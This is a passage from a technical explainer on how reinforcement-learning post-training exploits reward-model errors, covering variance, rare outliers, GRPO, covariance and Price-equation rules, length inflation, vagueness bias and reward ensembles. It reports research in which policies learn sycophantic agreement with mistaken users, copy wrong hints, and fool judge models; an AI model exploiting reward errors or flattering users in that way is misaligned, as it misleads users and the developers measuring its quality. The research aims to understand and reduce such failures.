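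Variance would be a misleading guide if rewards had no upper limit, because it squares each advantage. A one-in-a-trillion response whose reward is a million points above average would add 1 to the variance, even though no realistic training run would sample it. Razin and colleagues exclude this case by keeping rewards between −1 and 1. Their theorem also gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't ensure fast learning.

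They tested the effect of variance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's judgments, varying the share of training comparisons that came from the policy's own responses. A sixth reward model ranked every pair of responses exactly as ArmoRM did but with smaller gaps between the scores. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt.

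The accurate but compressed reward model had a variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the five proxies, and it raised the true reward significantly more slowly, even though the proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy did better than direct training on ArmoRM, whose own variance was 0.256. After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. These correlations come from a handful of reward functions, one of which was built to have low variance, so the exact figures mean little. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

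A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, bears more directly on which errors training exploits. For every starting policy, RM-Gemma-2B spread its scores for the policy's responses more widely than the other three reward models did, and it produced the largest gains in proxy reward. It was also inaccurate, so these gains did not carry over to the true reward. Training had exploited errors that varied among responses the policies were already writing.

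### Rare responses in a finite sample

The proofs assume exact gradients, but a real run updates only on the responses it draws. A behavior with probability p appears about once every 1/p samples. A run with 30,000 prompts, eight responses to each and four passes through the data draws 960,000 responses. A behavior with a probability of one in a million on every prompt has a 62% chance of appearing at least once in that run. At one in a hundred million, the chance is about 1%.

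An error confined to a few prompts must be far more probable than a general one for training to find it. The run draws almost a million responses, but only 32 for each prompt. If a trick has a probability of one in 10,000 and works on every prompt, the run samples it about 96 times. If the same trick earns reward on only one prompt, the chance of sampling it there at least once is 0.3%.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, sampled updates average out to the exact gradient, even when some responses are rare. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and an advantage of a million. It appears in only about one in a million samples, so the policy typically trains for a long time without it and then receives one enormous update, which could ruin the policy.

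GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes the enormous update. Let G responses share a prompt, with G − 1 of them scoring 0 and the last one scoring R. The mean is R/G and the standard deviation is R · √(G − 1) / G, so the advantage of the outlier is

(R − R/G) / (R · √(G − 1) / G) = √(G − 1)

R cancels, so the outlier's advantage doesn't depend on the size of its lead. With G = 8, the outlier's advantage is about 2.65, and each of the other seven responses gets −0.38. In a group of 64, the outlier's advantage would rise to 7.9. Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which gives the outlier 2.47 in a group of eight.

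In GRPO, how often a feature separates the responses within a group therefore matters much more than how many points it is worth. In the run described above, a preference for longer answers can affect the advantages in nearly all of the 120,000 groups, while an outlier that comes up once affects only one. The main experiments of Razin and colleagues and of Shang and colleagues use RLOO, which lacks this limit because it does not divide by the standard deviation, but both papers also include runs with GRPO.

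Sampling usually misses rare exploits, but one that is sampled even once can affect training. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is close to 1 for a surprising token and close to 0 for one that the policy would almost certainly have written. A strange response therefore tends to move the parameters more, per appearance, than a routine one with the same advantage. The update also makes the response more likely to be sampled again. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches and large steps, runs with the same starting policy reached different solutions depending on what they sampled first. Some learned the hack from starting points where exact-gradient training of the same length would not have learned it.

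### A check against real reward models

If errors on improbable responses hardly matter, a measure of reward-model quality should improve when it gives those errors less weight. Shang and colleagues tested this with 13 reward models and four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model on each reward model three times and recorded the average gain in true reward, again using ArmoRM as the stand-in. They then compared how well different accuracy measures predicted which reward models produced the largest gains.

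Standard accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks the preferred response to a prompt above the others. One variant does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average, since training should not make such responses more likely. This variant usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did. Another variant, which weighted each comparison by the probability of its responses, brought no consistent improvement. For every measure, the rank correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

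Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on improbable responses are not the main reason why standard accuracy predicts so poorly, at least for these models and data. This is discouraging for attempts to turn the proposition into a better benchmark, but it is a weak test of the proposition itself. To keep the numbers stable and avoid penalizing long responses, they weighted responses by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. If two 300-token responses have means of 0.5 and 0.4, the first is about 10²⁹ times as probable as the second, but its weight is only 1.25 times as large. The comparisons also came from UltraFeedback, a standard collection of model-written answers where strings like the one in the kettle example would be hard to find, so the experiment mostly reweighted one set of fluent answers against another.

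### Whether training looks for the highest score

Alex Turner drew a broader conclusion from the same mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He argues that reward makes a series of local changes to the model, so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation. This differs from the common description of reinforcement learning as a search for the behavior with the most reward. Mathematical guarantees that training reaches the best policy rely on conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying every action. If the model never tries an action, the reward for it can't shape the model's behavior, just as a drug can't shape the habits of someone who never takes it.

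Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* applies this to flawed reward functions. Turner is 95% confident that any score for a complicated real-world task will have inputs that fool it completely, because the space of inputs is so large. These flaws would be fatal for a system that searches for the highest score. On Turner's view, they matter much less in ordinary training, because the reward function only has to give useful updates on behavior that actually occurs. Turner quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who similarly argues that the samples drawn from the objective shape the model, so the objective's extreme optima deserve less concern.

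The first critic to reply to the 2022 essay accepts that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but points out that researchers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. The critic doubts that training departs from this goal in the particular ways Turner describes. Turner anticipates a similar objection in the essay, that training selects for high reward, and answers that selecting for reward is equally selecting for whatever accompanies it. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it.

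That answer is about what a model comes to want, but a model can exploit a reward error without wanting reward. A policy trained with a length bonus, for example, will write longer answers whatever its motives. Turner's claim about sampling, which rests on the product of probability and advantage, is the part of the argument that bears on whether training exploits broad biases or outliers. The toy models support this claim for any realistic amount of training. But Turner goes too far in dismissing the convergence theorems altogether, because the highest-scoring response in Geodesic's model does come to dominate if exact training continues long enough.

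The argument is weaker when something other than the update rule searches for high rewards. Best-of-n with a very large n selects for high scores directly, and so would a system that considers many plans and picks the one with the best predicted reward. The argument is also weaker for a model that works out the reward function and acts on it without practice, an exception raised in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*. Turner's 2022 essay leaves open how starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument. Such a model's training data includes text about graders, tests and the ways people cheat them, so it may write some exploits often enough for training to reinforce them from the first batch.

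## Proofs about shared features: why small broad errors add up

When every response has its own logit, raising one response's logit hardly affects the other responses. A language model computes every answer to every prompt from the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more probable also changes the probability of others, including answers the policy has never written. Small reward errors that push the parameters the same way on many prompts therefore add up, while an error confined to one string contributes to the update only through that string, weighted by its probability.

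### How one update spreads

In the logit equation of Shang and colleagues, a response z affects the logit of another response y through the inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, which is positive when the two have similar features and zero when they share none. A forty-sentence answer about kettles may be so rare that its own contribution is close to zero, but its logit still rises if the long answers the policy does write have positive advantages.

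The parameters themselves follow a simpler rule. They change at the rate

Σ p(z) · A(z) · φ(z) = Cov(φ, r)

which is the covariance between the features and the reward under the current policy. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to be high together. In training on many prompts, the parameters follow the average of this covariance over the prompts.

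Errors with no consistent direction mostly cancel when averaged over many prompts. Suppose a reward model randomly favors longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others, and the covariance between length and reward typically has a magnitude of 1. Over 10,000 prompts, the covariance would average out to about 0.01 in magnitude. A covariance of 0.1 with the same sign on every prompt would still average 0.1, which is ten times as large.

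Sampling noise also averages out over many batches, while the bias toward length remains. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point among the responses to a prompt, independent of length, and the reward model adds 0.1 points for each standard deviation of length. A batch of 128 responses estimates the covariance between reward and length with a standard error of about 0.09, so roughly one batch in eight pushes the policy toward shorter answers. After 100 batches, the standard error of the average is 0.009, and the push toward longer answers is clear.

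The features of a real network change during training. The gradient ∇ log p(y | x) replaces φ(y), and a small update on one response changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate times the advantage times the inner product of their gradients. A network can also distinguish between prompts, so what it learns from prompts about kettles may carry over only partly to prompts about tax law.

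*Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined how much updates have in common when models learn to reason on problems with checkable answers. Early in training, the part of the reward gradient that recurred across problems lay mostly in a six-dimensional space. Its dimensions were leading directions of the Fisher information matrix, along which a small change in the parameters alters the model's responses most. Moving along them brought out habits of thinking or formatting that the base model already had. Near step 20, the shared gradients weakened sharply, more responses hit the length limit, and learning shifted to diffuse updates that improved accuracy.

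### A behavior's covariance with reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a covariance rule for the KL-optimal policy. Their main concern is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the rule covers any behavior. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Since the KL-optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, the new average of g is the old average of g · exp(r/β)/Z, and subtracting the old average of g gives

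change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken under the base policy. If β is large compared with the rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is about Cov(g, r)/β. To first order, then, a behavior spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward.

For a yes-or-no behavior with probability P, the covariance equals

P · (1 − P) · (average reward with the behavior − average reward without it)

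Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, agreeing responses score half a point higher on average, and β is 5. Agreement then rises by 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.5 / 5 = 0.016, to 21.6%. If the base policy agreed only 1% of the time, the rise would be about 0.1 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues note that when a model's knowledge is firm and doesn't depend on what the user believes, there is almost no agreement with mistakes for training to amplify.

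Policy-gradient training with shared features can depart from this rule even at the first step. The average of g then changes at the rate

Σ Cov(g, φₖ) · Cov(φₖ, r)

with the sum running over the features k. Reward can change the behavior only through features that the policy is able to adjust, and one feature may bring another along. Take two features, length and a habit of checking one's work, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If reward has a covariance of 0.3 with checking and −0.05 with length, length changes at the rate −0.05 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.1. Answers get longer although longer answers score slightly worse.

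In *Steepest Paths First*, for example, the models' responses often grew longer even when longer responses to the same prompt were less likely to be correct. Based on this negative covariance between length and reward, one would wrongly expect shorter answers. The release of a general thinking habit could explain both the longer answers and the higher accuracy.

### How often reward favors agreement

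A reward model can learn from the people who label its training data to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that agreeing responses get a higher average reward than corrective ones exactly when the average log-odds of labelers preferring agreement to correction are positive. This result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers' choices exactly and that the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility.

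A reward model can favor correction on average even when labelers prefer the agreeing response in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward.

If labelers prefer answers that match what the user already believes, the reward model can overrate a claim when one user makes it and overrate the opposite claim when another user does. These answers differ in content but share a feature, agreement with the user, so the bias need not favor either side of a dispute.

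To measure the bias in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a mistaken user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in another, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer than when the user suggested one.

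They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n to ordinary responses from an instruction-tuned model, different from the one that had written the 128. As n grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often where it favored correction. The gap predicted the direction of the change even though it came from another model's responses, which suggests that the bias concerns agreement in general rather than one model's phrasing.

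However, best-of-n handles each prompt separately and changes no parameters, so this test supports the covariance rule but doesn't test whether errors add up across prompts. The closest evidence is that a model developers had trained with PPO agreed with mistaken users more often than its instruction-tuned starting point did. The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but they could still favor agreement on average if the gaps were larger on the remaining prompts. For example, if agreement led by 2 points on 35% of prompts and trailed by 0.5 on the rest, it would lead by almost 0.4 on average. The PPO model's training also included many other prompts and other differences in reward, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the increase.

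### When rare high scores reverse the direction

The first-order rule uses average rewards, but the exact formula averages exp(r/β), which gives much more weight to high rewards. Shapira and colleagues warn that under strong optimization, rare agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction the rule predicts.

Suppose half of the base policy's responses agree with a mistaken user and half correct the mistake. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing responses score 0, except for one in a thousand that scores 10. Corrections score 0.99 points higher on average, and at β = 5 the KL-optimal policy agrees 45% of the time, down from 50%. At β = 1 it agrees 89% of the time, almost always with one of the responses that score 10. Agreement rises above 50% when β is below about 1.45.

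Best-of-n is slower to find these responses. With n = 16, it returns a correction about 99% of the time. Its choice depends only on how responses rank, so raising the rare score from 10 to a million would make no difference. Shapira and colleagues express the shift under best-of-n as

n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. A successful sign test at moderate n therefore can't rule out a reversal caused by very rare responses.

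In theory, a developer can correct a broad bias toward agreement simply by subtracting a fixed number of points from every agreeing response on each prompt where the user is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base policy's level. They prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the KL-optimal policy. In the example above, the penalty at β = 1 is about 2.1 points. They have not tested how much of RLHF's benefit this correction preserves. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training could then exploit the detector's systematic errors.

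### The Price equation

The covariance rule for the KL-optimal policy compares the start of training with an ideal end. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 in his work on evolutionary biology, applies to each step in between. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) rederives it for language models.

Let s(x, y) be the amount of some trait, such as length or agreement, in response y to prompt x. Let ω(x, y) be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new probabilities add up to one, so the average of ω under the old policy is 1. This holds as long as the new policy writes nothing that was impossible under the old one. The trait's new average equals the old policy's average of ω · s, and therefore

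change in the average trait = average of ω · s − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common if the update raises the probability of responses that have more of it. If we treat all of training as one step to the KL-optimal policy, ω equals exp(r/β)/Z, and this result becomes the theorem of Shapira and colleagues.

For traits inside the model, the score of a given response may change when the parameters change. The full equation therefore adds the average of ω · Δs, where Δs is the change in that score. This term is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as agreeing with the user, because a given response has the same score no matter which version of the model wrote it.

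The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. It uses the new policy's probabilities, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting, not as a way to forecast training. Forecasting would also require a rule for how ω depends on reward, features and the details of the algorithm.

Soubki and colleagues first applied it to a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They rewarded a hidden quality and gave some responses a trait correlated with quality but with no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, an effect they call hitchhiking. Each prompt in the simulation has its own logits, so an update changes only the prompts in the current batch, and the policy has to learn each prompt separately.

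### A correct reward that taught models to copy hints

A language model can carry a trait over to questions it has never seen. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. The prompts said that someone had suggested a particular option. The reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the suggestion, so it contained no error.

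They varied how often the hints were right during training and ran three random seeds in each condition. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. They then measured how much the model depended on hints, using 512 other questions, each shown with two different wrong hints. The score was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when it was the hinted answer than when another option was. It is 0 if the model ignores hints and 1 if it always copies them.

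| Training hints that were right | Gain from copying instead of guessing | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| no hints | none | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | +0.25 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | +0.50 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | +0.65 | 2 of 3 |

The middle column follows from the setup, because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time and a copied hint is right as often as the hints are. Copying spread only in conditions where it beat guessing, as the covariance rule would suggest. With three runs per condition, the difference between one run and two means little.

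Doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward than copying in every condition, and the models could learn it, since those trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was present. The runs that ended up copying had settled on a strategy that was better than guessing but worse than calculating, much like the policies of Shang and colleagues that stagnate on a mediocre response. Some outcomes depended on chance, since runs in the same condition with different seeds ended up with different strategies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" to describe how the result of training depends on what a policy already does.

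Every update used new training questions, and the test used different questions and differently worded hints. A general tendency to follow the hint carried over to the test. A policy with separate logits for each prompt would have learned nothing about the test questions.

The Price equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.016 in every condition, averaged over seeds. The equation is an identity, so this accuracy mainly shows that about a thousand sampled responses per update and prompt version are enough to estimate the covariance well.

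A further experiment came closer to prediction. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems and followed 15 internal features identified with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components. Before training, they chose five features that were positively correlated with correct answers, five negatively correlated and five uncorrelated. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, while the uncorrelated ones stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of the change came by steps 3 to 5, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving afterwards. The initial correlation with reward thus predicted the direction of the change but not its size or later course.

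These results also complicate the diagnosis of reward errors. For a learned reward, the covariance with a trait has two parts:

Cov(s, proxy reward) = Cov(s, true reward) + Cov(s, reward error)

A trait can spread because it accompanies good answers, because the reward model overrates it, or both. If a trained model writes longer answers, that alone does not prove its reward model had a length bias.

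### Why varied training favors general habits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to replace largely qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that can be compared and tested. They verified the framework empirically on several training pipelines and models.

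Training variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to emerge. A simple count shows how variety could favor a general habit of this kind. Suppose a run draws a million responses, spread evenly over 10 environments. A local trick that works in one environment, where the policy tries it 1% of the time, appears 1,000 times. A general trick that the policy tries once in 10,000 responses in every environment appears 100 times. With 1,000 environments, the general trick still appears 100 times, but the local one appears only 10 times. If each appearance has the same advantage and all appearances of the general trick push the same parameters, training reinforces the general trick less than the local one with 10 environments, but more with 1,000.

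The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, as it would be if the required diversity were a power of the initial rarity. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, updates to the general pattern must also transfer between environments, and some motivations might spread because a model gets better at acting on them sooner.

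The same reasoning applies to errors in a reward model, such as the earlier example of a stock phrase that the base policy writes once in 100,000 responses and the reward model overrates by five points. If the error occurs on every prompt and the phrase is a single shared feature, then under exact-gradient training without a KL penalty the phrase takes over after a time of about 1 / (5 · 10⁻⁵), or 20,000. If the error occurs on only one of 30,000 prompts, the time is about 600 million.

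### A spike against a length bonus

Two errors in one reward model show how far an ideal policy and gradient training can differ. Suppose response length follows a normal distribution under the base policy, and the reward model adds 0.1 points for each standard deviation above the average. The reward model also gives 50 points to one string of average length (the spike), which the base policy writes with probability 10⁻¹². All responses are equally good, so any difference in reward is error.

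With β = 1, the KL-optimal policy multiplies the spike's probability by e⁵⁰, which gives it a weight of about 5 billion, compared with about 1 for all other responses together. The policy therefore produces an ordinary response only about twice in ten billion samples, and the spike the rest of the time. Those ordinary responses are longer by a tenth of a standard deviation.

With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the spike's own logit rises at first at a rate of 50 · 10⁻¹², and the spike takes over after a time of about 1 / (50 · 10⁻¹²) = 2 × 10¹⁰. Length has a single parameter θ, which adds θ times the standardized length to every response's logit and rises at the rate Cov(length, reward) = 0.1. If length is normally distributed, adding this term to the logits moves the average length by θ standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. By time 10, responses are one standard deviation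 longer, while the spike's logit has risen by less than a billionth.

The comparison so far has been between a policy with a penalty and training without one. Adding the same penalty to the gradient makes length level off after a few units of time, at a tenth of a standard deviation above its starting value. The spike still takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ units of time.

| Method | Spike | Length |
|---|---|---|
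| KL-optimal policy, β = 1 | nearly all the probability | up 0.1 standard deviations in the remaining responses |
| Exact gradients, no penalty | takes over at about 2 × 10¹⁰ | up 1 standard deviation by time 10 |
| Exact gradients, β = 1 | takes over at about 2 × 10¹⁰ | levels off at 0.1 standard deviations |

Training with the penalty moves the policy toward writing only the spike, as the theorems about ideal policies imply. For nearly all of training, though, the policy writes ordinary answers that are slightly too long.

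These figures depend on simplifications. The gradients are exact, so the spike contributes to every update, whereas a run of a million samples would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing it. Length is built in as a feature on a convenient scale, and doubling that scale would make length change four times as fast. The calculation also covers only one prompt. If there were 30,000 prompts and the spike worked on only one, the spike would need about 6 × 10¹⁴, while the length shift would take no longer than before.

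The length bonus must also stop at some point. Otherwise, the average reward without a penalty would reach 50 by time 5,000, and the spike would have no advantage left. Responses would reach the length limit long before that.

The most important assumption is that the spike shares no features with other responses. Suppose instead that the string is five standard deviations longer than average and responds to θ like any other response. As the length bonus moves the policy toward longer answers, the string's probability rises by a factor of e¹²·⁵, or about 270,000, by time 50. If the bonus leveled off then, the spike would take over after another 75,000 units of time instead of 2 × 10¹⁰. A million samples from the policy at time 50 would include the string with a probability of about 24%.

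## Controlled training experiments on length, vagueness and other known biases

If the calculation with the spike and the length bonus is realistic, training should produce longer answers well before it finds a rare outlier. To test this, researchers need to know the true reward, or at least measure a suspected feature before and after training.

### A large reward model as the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses for training and testing proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

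Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they are

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples, and return to its starting level at a KL divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000.

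Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula also accounts for the amount of preference data, and it fits with an R² of 97% to 99%. They report that it holds for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which reweights responses by their reward.

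These curves show how much true reward a policy loses, but not which errors caused the loss. If the average gold score drops by 0.1 points, every answer might have become slightly padded and lost 0.1, or one answer in a hundred might have turned into nonsense and lost 10.

The gold score also fell under best-of-n sampling. Even with n at 60,000, best-of-n would almost never draw a string with a probability of 10⁻¹², so such strings can't explain that decline. PPO could have found something rarer, but Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores for both methods, and PPO reached a slightly higher gold peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early.

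A gold model also cannot reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. If both overrate long answers, longer answers count as better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes policies that were trained against reasoning models as judges and learned to fool the gold judge as well. They reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

### How much of the gain was length

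*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the reward gained in training comes from length. The researchers trained Llama-7B models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT, with human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions; Stack, with technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences about conversations. They sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Any gain that remains at equal length must come from something other than length.

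| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

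The 2% for WebGPT is the most quoted figure but the least reliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bins contained responses from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average at 120 tokens, the share was 15%. Answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so there was less reward to gain by making them longer.

The WebGPT result allows for few outliers. A strange response that scored 100 points above ordinary answers of the same length could account for the whole 0.02 gain at equal length if it appeared once in 5,000 responses. If it had appeared much more often, the gain would have been larger, unless other responses had become worse. This limit doesn't apply to outliers that are themselves unusually long, because this method would attribute their reward to length.

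For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as normally trained ones in evaluations by language models that simulated human judges. These evaluations may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, whereas picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Training on length must also have improved something else, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler and so pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers.

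The length bias in the three sets of comparisons was small, with the longer answer preferred 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Most comparisons were hard for the reward models to learn, and their confident predictions, including many wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer.

Responses still grow longer during training with newer models and methods. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward that rescales scores by length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement in quality did not depend on longer responses.

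*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It also logged whether each of the 25,600 samples in each run was actually correct. Responses grew longer without any rise in reward, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

### Vague answers, hedged answers and lists

Claims about hedging seem to conflict because researchers measured different things. Some find that reward models favor vague answers, and others find that the models penalize uncertainty.

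*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines vagueness as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. A language model rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time, then rewrote the results to reverse the change, so that both versions in a pair carried the marks of rewriting. The study tested vagueness, length, jargon, list format and flattery this way, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models, built on Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

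For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, usually because the models scored the vague or jargon-filled version higher. In the vague version of one answer, exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", with no hedging such as "perhaps".

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models score hedged answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to questions from four benchmarks. All five reward models, four of them recent, preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

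A reward model can therefore overrate an answer that is both vague and confident. For example, "Exercise supports health" is hard to prove wrong and sounds confident, so it would gain from both biases. Reward models may also score uncertainty higher when it is expressed in numbers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "quantified uncertainty" among six features that may attract undeserved reward from RM-Mistral-7B, though the list comes from only 50 pairs of responses.

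List format is a milder case. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models chose the structured version about 90% of the time, but people liked lists almost as much, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs. In the reward models' training comparisons, structured answers won 65.5% of the time against plain prose. If the true reward is what most people prefer, most of this preference for lists is not an error.

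None of these tests trained a policy, and the pairs may differ in more than the intended feature. Shapira and colleagues raise this second concern about their own test of agreement, where the agreeing responses may also have been more encouraging.

One training experiment suggests that a policy need not exploit every bias in its reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against one of the five reward models that had marked down hedged answers. On trivia questions, the policy's average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% after, and its accuracy stayed at 56%. Perhaps the policy rarely hedged on the training prompts, so the bias could not favor some of its responses over others. Stating a confidence level when asked is also a different behavior from hedging in prose, and 600 steps is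 a short run.

### What averaging reward models leaves behind

Researchers can also learn about an exploit by testing whether it persists when training uses several reward models at once. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.45. Averaging does not reduce a bonus of 0.1 points per sentence that all five models share.

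Averaging protects poorly against a very large outlier. If one of the five models scores a nonsense string 1,000 points too high and the other four score it correctly, the average is still 200 points too high. Using the lowest of the five scores would remove the error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, a policy aligned to their mean reward approaches the best achievable true reward as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. It also proves that if the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the policy that is optimal for the biased average.

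Two early papers, both from 2023, disagreed about how much ensembles help in practice. Thomas Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles help but do not prevent several real exploits.

Much of this may be because Coste and colleagues used synthetic preference labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones. When a gold model supplies the labels, its quirks are treated as correct, and what remains is mostly estimation error, which varies from one proxy to the next. Human labels can favor a superficial feature, and every reward model trained on them can learn that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members differ in pretraining. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network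 start with the same internal representations, so they may make the same mistakes even when they are trained on different comparisons.

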